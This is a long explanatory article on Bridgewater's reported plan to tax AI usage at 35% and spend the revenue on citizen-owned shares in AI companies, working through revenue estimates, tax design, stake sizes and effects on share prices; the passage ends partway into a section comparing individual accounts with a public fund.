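# Bridgewater's October 2026 plan to buy public equity stakes in AI companies

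## What did Bridgewater propose?

Leaders of the American hedge fund Bridgewater Associates proposed that the United States tax the use of artificial intelligence and spend the revenue on shares in leading AI companies, which would then go to citizens. The proposal is part of a wider set of AI policy recommendations in the firm's paper of 4 August 2026. It became news on 5 October, when the New York Post reported that Bridgewater had been discussing its proposals with policymakers from both parties in Washington.

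A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces. A short English word is often one token, and a long one may be several. AI companies commonly bill for usage by the token. A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models, charged either on the number of tokens processed or on the price paid for them.

A company divides its ownership into equal parts called shares, and anyone who holds shares has an equity stake in the company. Shares usually carry a vote on matters such as the choice of directors, and a claim on dividends, the payments a company makes to its owners from its profits. If a household holds ten of a company's 1,000 shares, it owns 1% of the company and receives $500 when the company pays out $50,000 in dividends. But a company doesn't have to pay dividends, and fast-growing ones often reinvest their profits instead. Their shareholders then gain only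 if the share price rises, and get cash only by selling. If a plan gives shares to the public, a rule on whether people may sell them could matter as much as the number of shares they get.

### The firm and its leaders

Bridgewater was founded in 1975 and calls itself a global macro investor, meaning it tries to profit from broad changes in economies and markets, such as growth, inflation and interest rates, more than from picking individual companies. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* puts its size at more than $100 billion.

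Greg Jensen, the plan's most visible advocate, is the firm's managing chief investment officer and sits on its board. According to Bridgewater's profile page, *Greg Jensen*, he joined in 1996 and oversees its Pure Alpha strategy and AIA Labs, its in-house venture applying AI to investing. The profile also lists charitable work on the safe development of AI and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Nir Bar Dea is the sole chief executive. The board promoted him from deputy chief executive in January 2022, initially as co-chief executive with Mark Bertolini.

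Bridgewater has money at stake on both sides of its proposal. It has acknowledged that it would have to pay the tax and obey the regulations it recommends. It also invests in the AI sector, and observers quoted by the Post noted that smoother, less contested adoption of AI could benefit those investments. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax” to Fund Citizen Equity* (2026), a trade-press account of the Post's story, reports both points. These interests are a reason to look closely at who sells the shares and at what price, though they aren't evidence against the plan's merits.

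### From the August paper to the October report

Jensen and Bar Dea wrote *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime* with their colleagues Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario. On its research page, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bridgewater describes the paper as a case for immediate policy action to reduce the risks of "widespread societal disruption and catastrophic safety accidents".

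Eight days earlier, on 27 July, Jensen and the other two co-chief investment officers, Bob Prince and Karen Karniol-Tambour, had sent clients a memo on government intervention in AI with a rather different emphasis. Eastmoney's Chinese-language news report *桥水联席CIO警告：政府干预或会增加AI投资不确定性* (2026) quotes from it. The three wrote that regulation has a key role in making harmful outcomes less likely. They also warned that it could undermine the boom in AI investment by lowering the return on capital or just by making long-term investments more uncertain. A 35% tax on AI usage looks like it would do that. An investor can consistently think a policy necessary and warn clients about its cost, but the warning also applies to the public if the public is about to own the shares.

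On a quarterly call the next day, Jensen (2026, *A Critical Time for AI*) argued that increasingly capable models were raising safety risks, and that these risks justified regulation. He also expected the leading AI laboratories to face a "looming crunch for capital", in the words of the firm's summary. If he is right, the laboratories would care a great deal whether public money buys new shares, which would give the cash to the company, or existing shares, which would give it to current owners.

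Jensen and Bar Dea then took the argument to wider audiences. On 14 August they published a guest essay in The New York Times, partly about whether the benefits of AI would be broadly shared. On 27 August they recorded a conversation with Jim Haskel, who edits the firm's research letter, about regulation, the danger of a major safety incident and how to prepare for job losses. In September Jensen gave interviews on disasters caused by AI and on the concentration of computing power.

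After the Post's story, HedgeCo.Net wrote on 6 October that Bridgewater had moved from publishing research to "actively lobbying", but that is the outlet's own description. HedgeCo.Net and Hedgeweek both report informal discussions with policymakers of both parties. Neither names a policymaker or mentions a draft bill, and HedgeCo.Net ended by asking whether the ideas would find sponsors in Congress or "remain a thought experiment".

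Bridgewater's leaders have kept up the campaign since. On 14 October Jensen released a recording about AI and what the firm calls modern mercantilism, its term for a world in which governments increasingly organise trade and industry around national strength. On 26 October he and Bar Dea answered sceptics of AI regulation in a guest essay for The Economist, and two days later the firm posted a Bloomberg interview with Bar Dea. Bridgewater's short descriptions of these pieces mention neither the token tax nor share ownership. This is weak evidence of a retreat, because the firm's description of the August paper omits them too. The omissions suggest that the firm leads with safety and regulation when it presents its case, and that the press singled out public ownership as striking.

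### The plan, step by step

This account of the ownership plan relies on press reports, not the text of the August paper. Hedgeweek and HedgeCo.Net agree on all the main terms, but both were following the Post, so they do not independently confirm its report. Neither outlet gives the paper's title or date. Both describe a recent paper by Jensen, Bar Dea and other senior executives, and HedgeCo.Net adds that it called for immediate policy action, which fits the paper of 4 August.

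The plan starts with a 35% levy on AI usage. The levy presumably applies to the price of the usage rather than the number of tokens, although neither outlet spells this out. If so, a law firm that buys $1,000 of AI services would owe another $350 in tax. The levy would be harder to apply to a company that runs a model on its own machines, which may pay nobody for its tokens, or to an AI feature inside an office program, which may have no separate price. Critics have questioned whether metering AI usage for tax purposes is practical, according to HedgeCo.Net. Problems collecting the tax would also affect the ownership half of the plan, because the scheme can buy only as many shares as the tax pays for.

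Bridgewater estimates that the levy could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. That figure could be either the revenue for a single year or the total raised by then.

The money would then buy shares in leading AI companies, and ownership of those shares would pass to citizens. Bridgewater presents this as an alternative to a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. Jensen argues that shares give people a greater part in the economy than government cash does and leave politicians less say over who gets what and when.

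Hedgeweek uses the phrase "direct equity" for what citizens would receive, and HedgeCo.Net describes the ownership as going "directly to citizens". This wording most naturally suggests individual accounts, in which each citizen owns shares in his or her own name. It fits less well with a pooled fund, in which one public body holds all the shares on the public's behalf. A pooled fund would also be harder to reconcile with Jensen's wish to keep politicians at a distance. Still, this is an inference from journalists' phrasing, which could also describe a scheme that gave each citizen a tradable unit in a common fund.

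### Other uses for the same money

Bridgewater would use revenue from an AI tax to buy shares, and says it could also go toward lower taxes on workers and support for people who lose their jobs to automation. The firm argues that work done by AI should not have a tax advantage over work done by people. In the United States, wages are subject to payroll taxes, but payments for the same work by an AI system are not.

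Neither Hedgeweek nor HedgeCo.Net reports any ranking of these uses or any split of the money between them. Hedgeweek writes that Bridgewater "proposes" buying shares, but that the revenue "could potentially" pay for tax cuts and support. This difference may mean that the paper puts share purchases first, or it may equally be the reporter's wording.

The order matters because money spent on a tax cut cannot also buy shares. Splitting $600 billion evenly among the three uses would leave $200 billion for shares. The uses also benefit different people. A retired person gains nothing from a lower tax on wages but would presumably receive shares as a citizen. Someone who has just lost a job to automation may need cash this month far more than a small holding in a technology company.

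If the tax system favours machines over workers, a tax on AI usage narrows the gap whatever the government does with the proceeds. Equal treatment is therefore a reason for the tax, but not for buying shares in particular. The case for buying shares depends on Jensen's separate claim that ownership serves people better than cash.

Bridgewater's other proposals do not require public stakes in AI companies. It wants tougher supervision of companies that control more than about 5% of US or global AI computing capacity. It also wants the government to interview staff at AI laboratories regularly about the risks of new models and what the laboratories are doing about them.

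### What the plan leaves open

Some gaps in the reported terms are normal for a policy idea at this stage, but others determine what kind of scheme it is. For example, neither Hedgeweek nor HedgeCo.Net mentions a permanent fund. If the tax is annual, the share purchases will be too, and someone will have to hold the shares until they reach citizens, which could take days or years. Even a scheme without a permanent state fund therefore needs a temporary holder and rules for how that holder handles shareholder votes.

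The reported terms also do not specify who would buy the shares. Critics evidently assume it would be the government, since HedgeCo.Net reports them asking whether "requiring the government to purchase AI shares" would amount to more public support for the industry.

The table sets the terms that the two outlets attribute to Bridgewater beside the choices that a working scheme would still have to make.

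| Point | Reported terms | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 35% levy on AI usage | What exactly the 35% applies to, and who pays it over |
| Revenue | As much as $600 billion by 2030 | Whether this is one year or a total, and how much of it goes to shares |
| Companies | "Leading AI companies" | Who picks them, and whether chip makers, cloud providers or companies not listed on a stock exchange count |
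| Buyer | None named | The Treasury, a new agency or a private manager |
| Source of the shares | Nothing | Existing shares from current owners, or new shares from the companies |
| Resale | Nothing | Whether citizens may sell at once, after a waiting period or never |
| Votes | Nothing | Whether citizens vote their own shares, someone votes for them, or the shares carry no vote |
| Recipients | "Citizens" and "ordinary Americans" | Whether children, citizens abroad and non-citizen residents qualify, and whether everyone gets the same amount |
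| Permanent fund | None mentioned | Whether any public body keeps shares for the long term |

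## How much of the AI companies could the tax buy?

To raise $600 billion from a 35% levy, the government would need about $1.7 trillion of AI spending to tax. The American economy produces a little over $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so it matters a great deal whether the estimate covers one year or several.

### One year's revenue or several years'

Suppose that $600 billion is the total collected by the end of 2030, that the tax starts in 2027, and that taxed spending doubles every year. Spending would have to grow from about $114 billion in 2027 to $914 billion in 2030. The tax would bring in $40 billion in the first year, then $80 billion, $160 billion and $320 billion in the following years.

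If $600 billion is instead the revenue for 2030 alone, spending on the same doubling path has to start at $214 billion and reach $1.7 trillion. The government would collect about $1.1 trillion by the end of 2030 and, unless spending then fell, at least another $600 billion each year after that. For comparison, the federal corporate income tax raised about $530 billion in the 2024 fiscal year.

Either reading is possible. The Asia Business Daily's *World's Largest Hedge Fund on AI Boom* reports Bridgewater's estimate that four big technology companies will invest about $650 billion in 2026. Companies that invest this much are betting on very large sales, which may not come. Jensen warned in July that regulation, trouble with adoption and competition from cheaper models could hold back the laboratories' revenue growth. A 35% tax would slow it further. The cumulative reading requires only about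 half as much spending in 2030 as the other, so it's safer to plan around. The words "as much as" in Hedgeweek's report suggest that even this is the top of a range.

### What the tax would cover

An American tax would most naturally fall on customers in the United States. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper urging AI researchers to study token taxes, proposes charging the tax where the customer uses the tokens, so that a company couldn't escape it by moving its data centres abroad. Under this design, the US wouldn't tax a German firm's spending on an American model, but that spending would still add to the American company's value, and so to the price the public would pay for its shares.

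Whether businesses pay the tax matters even more. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, exempting a chatbot that one business supplies to another. In this they follow the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), whose paper examines which taxes suit an economy where AI does more and more of the work. The usual argument for such an exemption is that taxing business inputs can lead to tax being charged on top of tax. A software company pays the tax on the tokens it buys and raises its price to cover it, and its customer may then owe tax on the higher price.

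Taxing only final consumption fits badly with Bridgewater's aim of ending the tax advantage of AI-generated work over human work, because a lot of that work happens inside businesses. A law firm that used a model in place of a paralegal would owe no tax. If businesses accounted for two-thirds of AI spending, exempting them would cut revenue from $600 billion to $200 billion. Bridgewater's estimate therefore probably assumes that businesses pay the tax, which Irwin and colleagues advise against.

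Writers from the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, oppose any special tax on AI and argue in Fortune (2026) for simple rules, low rates and broad bases. A 35% tax on one kind of spending has a high rate and a narrow base, and buyers can usually avoid a narrow tax more easily than a broad one by spending their money elsewhere.

AI companies already track tokens to bill their largest customers, as Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who wants an AI tax to pay for a jobs programme, points out. Irwin and colleagues would add a percentage to that bill, so a 10% tax on a $1 charge would be 10 cents, and would have the cloud company that runs the model check the token count. The cloud company would first compare the reported tokens with its own records. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort an auditor would get access to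 the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two checks are still unsolved research problems. A provider can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way, and some models generate hidden reasoning tokens that an outsider can't count. Taxing the price avoids much of this, because the tax office can work from the invoice. For companies that run models on their own machines, and so have no invoice, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into a register of advanced chips and into monitoring built into the hardware.

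### How the tax would shrink its own base

Customers usually buy less of something when its price goes up. Economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, written *e*. If *e* is 1, a 1% rise in price cuts the quantity bought by about 1%. Let *B* be what customers would have spent without the tax and *t* the tax rate, and suppose that AI companies pass the whole tax on to their customers. The price then rises by a factor of (1 + *t*), usage shrinks by a factor of (1 + *t*)^*e*, and the revenue is

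*t* × *B* × (1 + *t*)^(−*e*)

The table applies this to a 35% tax on $1.7 trillion of untaxed spending.

| Price elasticity | Fall in usage | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $600 billion |
| 0.5 | 14% | $516 billion |
| 1 | 26% | $444 billion |
| 2 | 45% | $329 billion |
| 4 | 70% | $181 billion |

Neither Hedgeweek nor HedgeCo.Net reports whether Bridgewater allowed for this response. If the firm just took 35% of a forecast of spending without the tax, and *e* is 1, the tax would actually raise about $444 billion.

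AI companies could absorb the tax instead of passing it on to customers, but this wouldn't increase the tax revenue. If a customer still pays $100 in total, the company keeps about $74 and the government gets about $26. That share of $1.7 trillion in spending is again $444 billion.

Irwin and colleagues say more research is needed on how sensitive AI-intensive firms are to price, so any value of *e* is a guess. The true value is probably higher over several years than over a few months, since firms need time to switch suppliers or set up their own models. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, objects that a tax on American providers would push American business customers towards foreign ones. Taxing the customer's purchase wherever the seller is based would answer part of this objection, though the government would have trouble collecting from a foreign seller with no American office.

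Beyond a certain point, raising the tax rate reduces revenue. In this formula, revenue peaks at *t* = 1/(*e* − 1) if the elasticity *e* is above 1. For an elasticity of 2, the peak is a 100% tax, far above Bridgewater's rate. The peak drops to 35% only when the elasticity reaches about 3.9. That would be a very strong response for AI as a whole, but it's easier to imagine for a single provider whose customers have an untaxed substitute.

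The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* explains that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, so a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. Bridgewater's share purchases depend on customers continuing to use AI despite the tax. Whenever the more equal tax treatment leads an employer to keep a worker, the tax raises less money to buy shares.

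Falling prices complicate the forecast further. Token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years running, according to the AI Daily Brief. That figure probably describes the price of a fixed level of ability, and customers who keep moving to the newest models save much less. Still, a fixed tax per token could soon exceed the price of the token. A percentage tax avoids this problem, but its revenue depends on total spending. If prices halve, usage has to double to keep revenue the same.

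### From revenue to a stake

The stake is the money spent on shares divided by the market value of the companies. A publicly traded company's market value is its share price times its number of shares.

In a rival plan, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies. *Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund for Americans* (Miller, 2026) puts the expected proceeds at about $7 trillion, which implies a total value of about $14 trillion for these companies in June 2026. Bridgewater's $600 billion would buy about 4.3% of their stock.

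That figure almost certainly covers more than the companies that mainly develop models. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was worth $5 trillion by itself in October 2025. Model developers alone would be worth much less in total, so the same money would buy a much larger share of them. The table below uses the $14 trillion total implied by Miller's figure, along with three round numbers chosen to show the range. Of these, $2 trillion and $4 trillion are for developers alone, and $25 trillion is for a list that includes all the big chipmakers and cloud companies.

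| Money spent on shares | Companies worth $2 trillion | Worth $4 trillion | Worth $14 trillion | Worth $25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 30% | 15% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| $444 billion (elasticity of 1) | 22% | 11% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| $200 billion (a third of $600 billion) | 10% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The bottom row assumes an even split between shares and Bridgewater's two other uses for the money.

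These percentages are for existing shares. If the companies issue new shares instead, the public's money adds to their value, so the stake is the money divided by their old value plus that money. For $600 billion, the stake falls from 30% to 23% if the companies are worth $2 trillion, but only from 4.3% to 4.1% if they are worth $14 trillion.

If $600 billion is annual revenue, the top row shows the stake that one year's revenue would buy. Five such years at unchanged prices would give the public 21% of the $14 trillion group. If $600 billion is instead the total raised through 2030, the public would hold 4.3% at the end of that year, and later purchases would depend on how much more the tax raised.

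### Which companies would qualify

The choice of which companies to list affects the size of the stake more than most of the uncertainty about revenue does. Raising the elasticity from 0 to 1 cuts the stake by about a quarter, while going from a list of companies worth $2 trillion to one worth $25 trillion cuts it by more than nine-tenths, from 30% to 2.4%. A 30% stake would probably make the public the largest shareholder in many of the companies, whereas a 2.4% stake would make it one sizeable investor among several, with a holding that might then be divided among more than 300 million people.

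The same $600 billion buys $600 billion of shares whether the list of companies is short or long, so owning a bigger percentage of each isn't necessarily a better investment. The choice of companies determines which profits the public has a claim on. If competition from cheaper models drives down the price of AI, as Jensen fears, developers may earn little while chipmakers, cloud companies or ordinary businesses that use AI keep the gains. A wide list protects the public against a wrong guess about who will profit, but it also includes businesses, such as online shopping and advertising, that depend less on AI.

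A list of only AI developers is hard to draw up. Google builds its Gemini models inside Alphabet, a publicly traded company that earns most of its money from advertising, and the public cannot buy shares in Gemini alone. Leaving Alphabet out would omit a leading developer, but including it would add trillions of dollars to the total.

Sanders's bill deals with this by setting a threshold, which Miller gives as more than $200 million a year in AI-related revenue. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, refers to "the largest AI companies". Whether Nvidia qualifies depends on how AI revenue is defined. It does if the definition includes sales of chips to data centres, but may not if only sales of AI services count.

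Bridgewater hasn't tied the share purchases to its own threshold for supervision, which is control of 5% of computing capacity. Very few companies could meet that threshold at once, and it would favour owners of data centres. A developer that rents its computers might or might not qualify, depending on what "control" means.

Someone would also have to decide how to divide the money among the companies. Spending in proportion to market value would give the public the same percentage of each one. Spending the same amount on each would produce very uneven stakes, since $60 billion is 1.2% of a company worth $5 trillion and 60% of a company worth $100 billion.

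### Companies with no market price

The government could buy shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia on the stock market on any trading day. OpenAI and Anthropic grew by selling stakes privately to chosen investors at negotiated prices. While a developer stays private, the government has to find a willing seller, and the company can often block or limit the sale.

A private company's price is also less reliable. When investors pay $10 billion for 2% of one, the press reports that it is worth $500 billion. But those investors often get special rights, such as being repaid first if the company fails, and nobody has tested whether the other 98% would sell at the same price. If the company is really worth $400 billion, the public should get 2.5% for its $10 billion rather than 2%.

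A listing gives a company a public price, but companies often offer only a small fraction of their shares at first, and founders, staff and early investors commonly agree not to sell theirs for about six months. If a developer offered 10% of its shares, a public buyer who wanted 15% would need more than were on the market, and would push up the price long before getting them all. The buyer could wait for more shares to reach the market or ask the company to issue new ones.

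Anyone who buys shares in Microsoft, Amazon or Google indirectly owns a small part of a private AI developer, because Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and the other two have stakes in Anthropic. A total that includes both Microsoft and OpenAI at full value counts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI twice, which makes the public's percentage look smaller than it is.

### Buying over several years

The stakes in the table are calculated as if the government spent all the money at one price, but the tax would raise it year by year. If revenue doubled each year, from $40 billion in 2027 to $320 billion in 2030, the public would end up with 15% of a group of companies worth $4 trillion at the start, provided their value stayed the same. If their value grew by 25% a year, the four annual purchases would come to 1%, 1.6%, 2.6% and 4.1%, or about 9% in all. More than half of the money would come in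 the last year, when the shares would cost almost twice as much as at the start.

A crash would make shares cheaper, but it would probably also reduce the tax's revenue, because weak spending on AI is one of the most likely causes of a crash. If the companies lost half their value after the first year and revenue stayed at $40 billion, the public would end up owning 7% of them. The scheme would tend to do most of its buying when AI companies were booming and their shares were expensive. Keeping some money in reserve in good years could reduce this problem, but the scheme would buy less if prices never fell.

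The public's stake can also shrink after the purchase. Jensen expects the laboratories to run short of capital and, according to The Asia Business Daily, has warned about the industry's growing reliance on outside money. Companies often raise such money by issuing shares. If the public holds 10% of a company and the company issues 20% more shares, the public's stake falls to 8.3% unless it buys some of the new ones. The stake needn't lose value, because the company now has the new investors' cash. But to keep the same percentage, the government would have to spend part of each year's tax revenue on new shares in companies it already partly owned.

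## Would the purchases enrich AI companies and their present owners?

HedgeCo.Net reports that critics have asked whether having the government buy AI shares would amount to further public support for the industry. The federal government already invests in companies it considers strategic. Fortune (2026) counts 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion, in fields from defence to semiconductors. The $600 billion in purchases that Bridgewater proposes would be about 22 times as much.

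If the government pays $100 for a share worth $100, it doesn't enrich the seller, who has swapped one asset for another of equal value. Present owners gain if the government overpays, if its buying pushes up the price, or if it rescues a company that private investors would no longer fund. But they lose whatever the tax takes from the companies' profits.

### Buying existing shares

Suppose the government spends $100 of token tax revenue on existing Microsoft shares. The seller, perhaps a pension fund or a retiring executive, gets the cash, and Microsoft benefits only indirectly. If the purchases raise Microsoft's share price, the company can use fewer shares to pay staff or buy other companies.

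At an unlisted developer, the sellers would mostly be founders, employees and early investors. They often have trouble selling their shares, so a government buyer would help them even at a fair price. The Treasury would get some of the money back, since the federal tax on long-term capital gains is up to 23.8%. A founder whose shares cost almost nothing would pay nearly $24 of every $100 in tax, while a pension fund would generally pay nothing.

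### Buying new shares

If a developer worth $400 billion, with 4 billion shares at $100 each, sells $100 billion of new shares to the government, the cash raises its value to $500 billion. The price of the new shares determines how the government and the existing owners divide that value.

| Price of a new share | Public's stake | Value of that stake | Effect on earlier owners |
|---|---|---|---|
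| $80 | 23.8% | $119 billion | Lose $19 billion |
| $100 | 20% | $100 billion | None |
| $125 | 16.7% | $83 billion | Gain $17 billion |

This assumes that each dollar the company raises adds a dollar to its value, but it can add more when capital is scarce, as Jensen expects it to be for the laboratories. According to Eastmoney, he and the other chief investment officers wrote in their July memo that the growth of the AI trade depends on investors' willingness to fund a build-out that now needs a great deal of capital. If a developer had half-finished data centres and nobody else to fund the rest, raising $100 billion might add $150 billion to its value. If it sold the new shares at $100 each, the earlier owners would gain $40 billion and the public $10 billion.

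The subsidy objection is strongest when private investors no longer want to buy, because the public would be rescuing existing investors from a bad investment. But a company desperate for money would have little bargaining power, so the government could insist on a lower price. If private investors are still eager to buy, public money would mostly replace theirs and change little.

Neither Hedgeweek nor HedgeCo.Net reports whether Bridgewater plans to buy existing shares or newly issued ones. Hedgeweek's wording, "acquire shares in leading AI companies", most naturally suggests buying from current holders. Buying new shares would better fit Jensen's forecast of a capital shortage.

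If the companies bore the whole tax and the government spent it all on their new shares, they would get their cash back and the public would own the shares. The result would be much like that of a tax payable in newly issued stock, which the LPE Project has published a case for.

### What the tax does to share prices

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect. The tax would lower those profits even if companies added all of it to their customers' bills, because customers would buy less. At a price elasticity of 1, a company loses $26 of every $100 of sales it would have made without the tax, and the government collects $26. If running the models costs 40 cents per dollar of sales, the lost sales would have brought in about $16 of profit, so the owners lose about 60 cents for each dollar the government raises. They lose about 28 cents at an elasticity of 0.5 and about $1.41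 at an elasticity of 2.

A developer that is turning customers away for lack of computing power would lose less, because waiting customers would replace those who cut back. A developer whose customers can easily switch to a model on their own machines would lose more, because it might have to absorb part of the tax. Some companies that sell no tokens would also lose. Nvidia, for example, would receive fewer chip orders if developers expected fewer sales.

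How much of the tax the owners would bear also depends on its form. Eastmoney's *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026) reports that Jensen said on a podcast in September that the government could tax AI's work much as it taxes people's income, based on the income the AI generates. If he meant a tax on AI companies' profits, their owners would probably bear more of it than they would of a tax on each sale, because a profits tax is harder to pass on to customers.

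Share prices would fall when investors began to expect the tax, possibly long before anyone paid it. The people who held the shares at that point would bear the loss. Later buyers, including the public, would pay the lower price.

### What a large buyer does to share prices

An announced government buyer would push share prices up, but economists disagree about how much. In the simplest theory, the buyer's identity hardly affects the price, because a share is worth its portion of the company's future profits and investors will sell to anyone who pays much more than that.

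The financial economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen challenged this view in a 2021 working paper, *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*. They estimated that each dollar moved into US stocks raises the total value of the stock market by about $5. They argue that this happens because many investors follow fixed rules and so respond very little to prices. Take a fund that must keep 80% of its money in shares and holds $80 of shares and $20 of bonds. If share prices rise by 10%, its shares are worth $88 and its total holdings $108. Since 80% of $108 is $86.40, it sells just $1.60 of shares, about 2% of its shareholding. If every investor behaved like this, buying 2% of the market would push prices up by about 10%.

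The effect of purchases on share prices is hard to measure because good news makes people buy shares and also raises prices directly. Gabaix and Koijen used quarterly data on purchases by large groups of investors, such as pension funds, mutual funds and foreigners. They removed the movements the groups had in common, which might reflect shared news, and examined how prices moved with the remaining purchases.

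If this step doesn't remove all the shared news, the estimate will wrongly include its effect in the effect of buying. Jules van Binsbergen, Benjamin David and Christian Opp have also argued that such estimates go wrong when they ignore how long investors expect a price change to last. Research on single companies is another reason for caution. When a company joins the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, funds that track the index have to buy its shares. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that a company's shares rose by an average of 7.4% when it joined in the 1990s, but by less than 1% in the 2010s. Markets seem to have become better at absorbing purchases that investors expect.

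Even if the $5 estimate is right, most of that gain wouldn't go to AI companies, because it is spread over the whole stock market. Buying one company's shares usually raises its value by closer to $1 per dollar spent, because investors who find the shares expensive can switch to another company's. If AI companies made up a fifth of the market, each dollar spent on their shares would raise their value by about $1.80. Of that, $1 would be their part of the market-wide rise, and the other 80 cents would come from the government buying their shares rather than other companies'. The remaining $3.20 would go to shareholders of other companies.

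The closest real case is in Japan, where the central bank, the Bank of Japan, bought exchange-traded funds from 2010 to 2024 and ended up owning about 7% of the Japanese stock market. These funds hold a basket of shares and themselves trade on the stock market. Many of them tracked the Nikkei 225, an index that gives more weight to companies with a high price per share, whatever their size. Far more of the bank's money therefore went to some companies than to others of similar value, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Andrea Barbon and Virginia Gianinazzi used these differences to measure the effect on prices, and found a lasting rise of roughly 1% for each 1% of a company's shares that the bank bought.

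Ben Charoenwong, Randall Morck and Yupana Wiwattanakantang found that the companies that benefited most from the bank's purchases issued more new shares but largely kept the proceeds as cash and short-term investments. The programme helped shareholders more than it increased investment in buildings and machines. AI developers would probably invest more of the proceeds, because they don't have enough money to build all the data centres they want.

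The Japanese results may also understate the effect on prices. The Bank of Japan took more than 13 years to build a 7% stake, whereas Bridgewater's tax could fund the purchase of a 15% stake in a $4 trillion group of companies by 2030.

### When the two effects cancel out

Suppose the tax raises $40 billion every year, all of it spent on shares in a group of companies worth $4 trillion. The tax reduces the companies' profits by $10 billion a year, a quarter of what it raises. If investors value the companies at 20 times their annual profits, the tax lowers their value by $200 billion. Now suppose investors expect five years of purchases, or $200 billion in all, and each dollar spent adds one dollar to the group's value. The purchases then offset the loss from the tax, and the present owners neither gain nor lose.

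Suppose investors count on *N* years of purchases, and each dollar spent raises the group's value by *M* dollars. With the companies valued at 20 times profits, the owners break even if the tax costs them *N* × *M* / 20 of the revenue it raises, and lose if it costs them more.

| Rise in value per dollar spent | 1 year of purchases | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
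| $1 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| $2 | 10% | 50% | 100% |

At an elasticity of 1, the tax costs owners about 60% of the revenue, and they lose in every case except the one in the bottom right corner. At an elasticity of 0.5, it costs them about 28%, and they gain in three of the nine cases.

These figures apply only if the public keeps the shares. If citizens sell theirs immediately, the shares return to the market and most of the price effect disappears, but the tax continues. The purchases benefit present owners most if the public can't sell and investors trust that Congress will keep buying for a decade.

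Compared with no tax at all, the plan would probably leave the owners of AI companies worse off, though this depends on guesses about demand and about how far ahead investors look. Compared with a token tax that paid for lower taxes on workers, the plan would leave them better off by the full effect of the purchases on share prices. The subsidy objection is therefore weak as a criticism of the whole package, but serious as a criticism of spending the money on shares.

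### Bridgewater's own interests

Bridgewater says it would have to pay the tax itself, but its investments probably matter more to it. If it held $10 billion of AI shares, a 1% rise in their price would be worth $100 million, as much as the tax on about $286 million of AI usage.

A hedge fund can make money from falling prices as well as rising ones, and outsiders can't tell which would benefit Bridgewater. Investment firms of its size must disclose their US-listed shares every quarter, but those filings don't include bets that a price will fall. Bridgewater's papers don't show how it has invested either. It warns in the disclaimer to a paper on AI spending that its actual positions "may, and often will, vary" from its conclusions.

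Jensen was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Eastmoney. If he still has those stakes, a government that bought existing shares in private developers would be a new buyer for the kind of shares he owns.

The July warnings are evidence both for and against the suspicion that Bridgewater is acting in its own financial interest. Anyone who owns AI shares and expects a shortage of capital has good reason to want a buyer with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. But in its client memo, Bridgewater named changes in government policy and disappointing scientific progress among the main risks to AI investment, ahead of higher interest rates and a falling stock market. A week later it published a paper calling for immediate government action, which would be an odd choice if it only wanted to protect its AI holdings.

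Jensen's other positions are hard to explain by self-interest too. In September he said slowing the AI industry might be the best strategy, and suggested making developers or the businesses that use AI responsible for crimes their programs commit. Either measure would probably reduce the value of AI companies.

Bridgewater may be right despite its financial interest, and people who invest in AI for a living may understand the industry's finances better than most. Anyone can check the case for public ownership without trusting Bridgewater. But policymakers should get advice on details, such as which companies qualify and what the government pays, from people who don't own the shares.

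### Limiting the gain to present owners

The government could buy new shares below the market price, so that existing owners give up some value in return for the money. It did this in August 2025, when it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in new shares at about a sixth below the market price. It paid with grants, most of which Intel was already due to receive. But a company with other sources of money could refuse such terms unless the law required it to accept them.

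For existing shares, the government could buy small amounts over a long period and publish its purchases only afterwards, which would make it harder for traders to buy first and resell to the government at a higher price. Including more companies would also help by spreading the purchases over a larger market. The law could divide the money by a fixed formula and forbid extra purchases from a company in trouble, so that the scheme doesn't become a rescue fund. But traders could use a public formula to predict what the government will buy, so preventing favouritism may make it harder to get a good price.

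A more radical change would be to acquire warrants instead of shares. A warrant is a right to buy a share from the company later at a price fixed today. *AI Is Moving Fast*, published by the New York civic group Citizens Union, sets out a plan that combines a token tax with warrants that pay off only if AI companies are extremely successful at replacing human labour. If a share trades at $100 and the warrant lets the government buy it for $300, the public gains $200 if the price reaches $500 and nothing if it stays below $300. Present owners would get little immediate benefit, because the government wouldn't be buying their shares or putting large sums into the company. But the public would get nothing from companies that did only moderately well.

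## Should citizens hold the shares themselves, or should a public fund?

Jensen thinks shares would give citizens a fuller part in the economy than cash would, and give politicians less say over how and when benefits arrive. Both advantages are greatest if each citizen owns the shares outright. A pooled fund would leave officials in charge of the money, but it could do several things that about 320 million small accounts can't.

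### The case for individual accounts

If AI moves a large part of the country's income from wages to profits, shareholders' wealth will grow with those profits, while people who get a fixed cash payment will have to wait for Congress to raise it. Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used to favour a basic income but has since said he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates".

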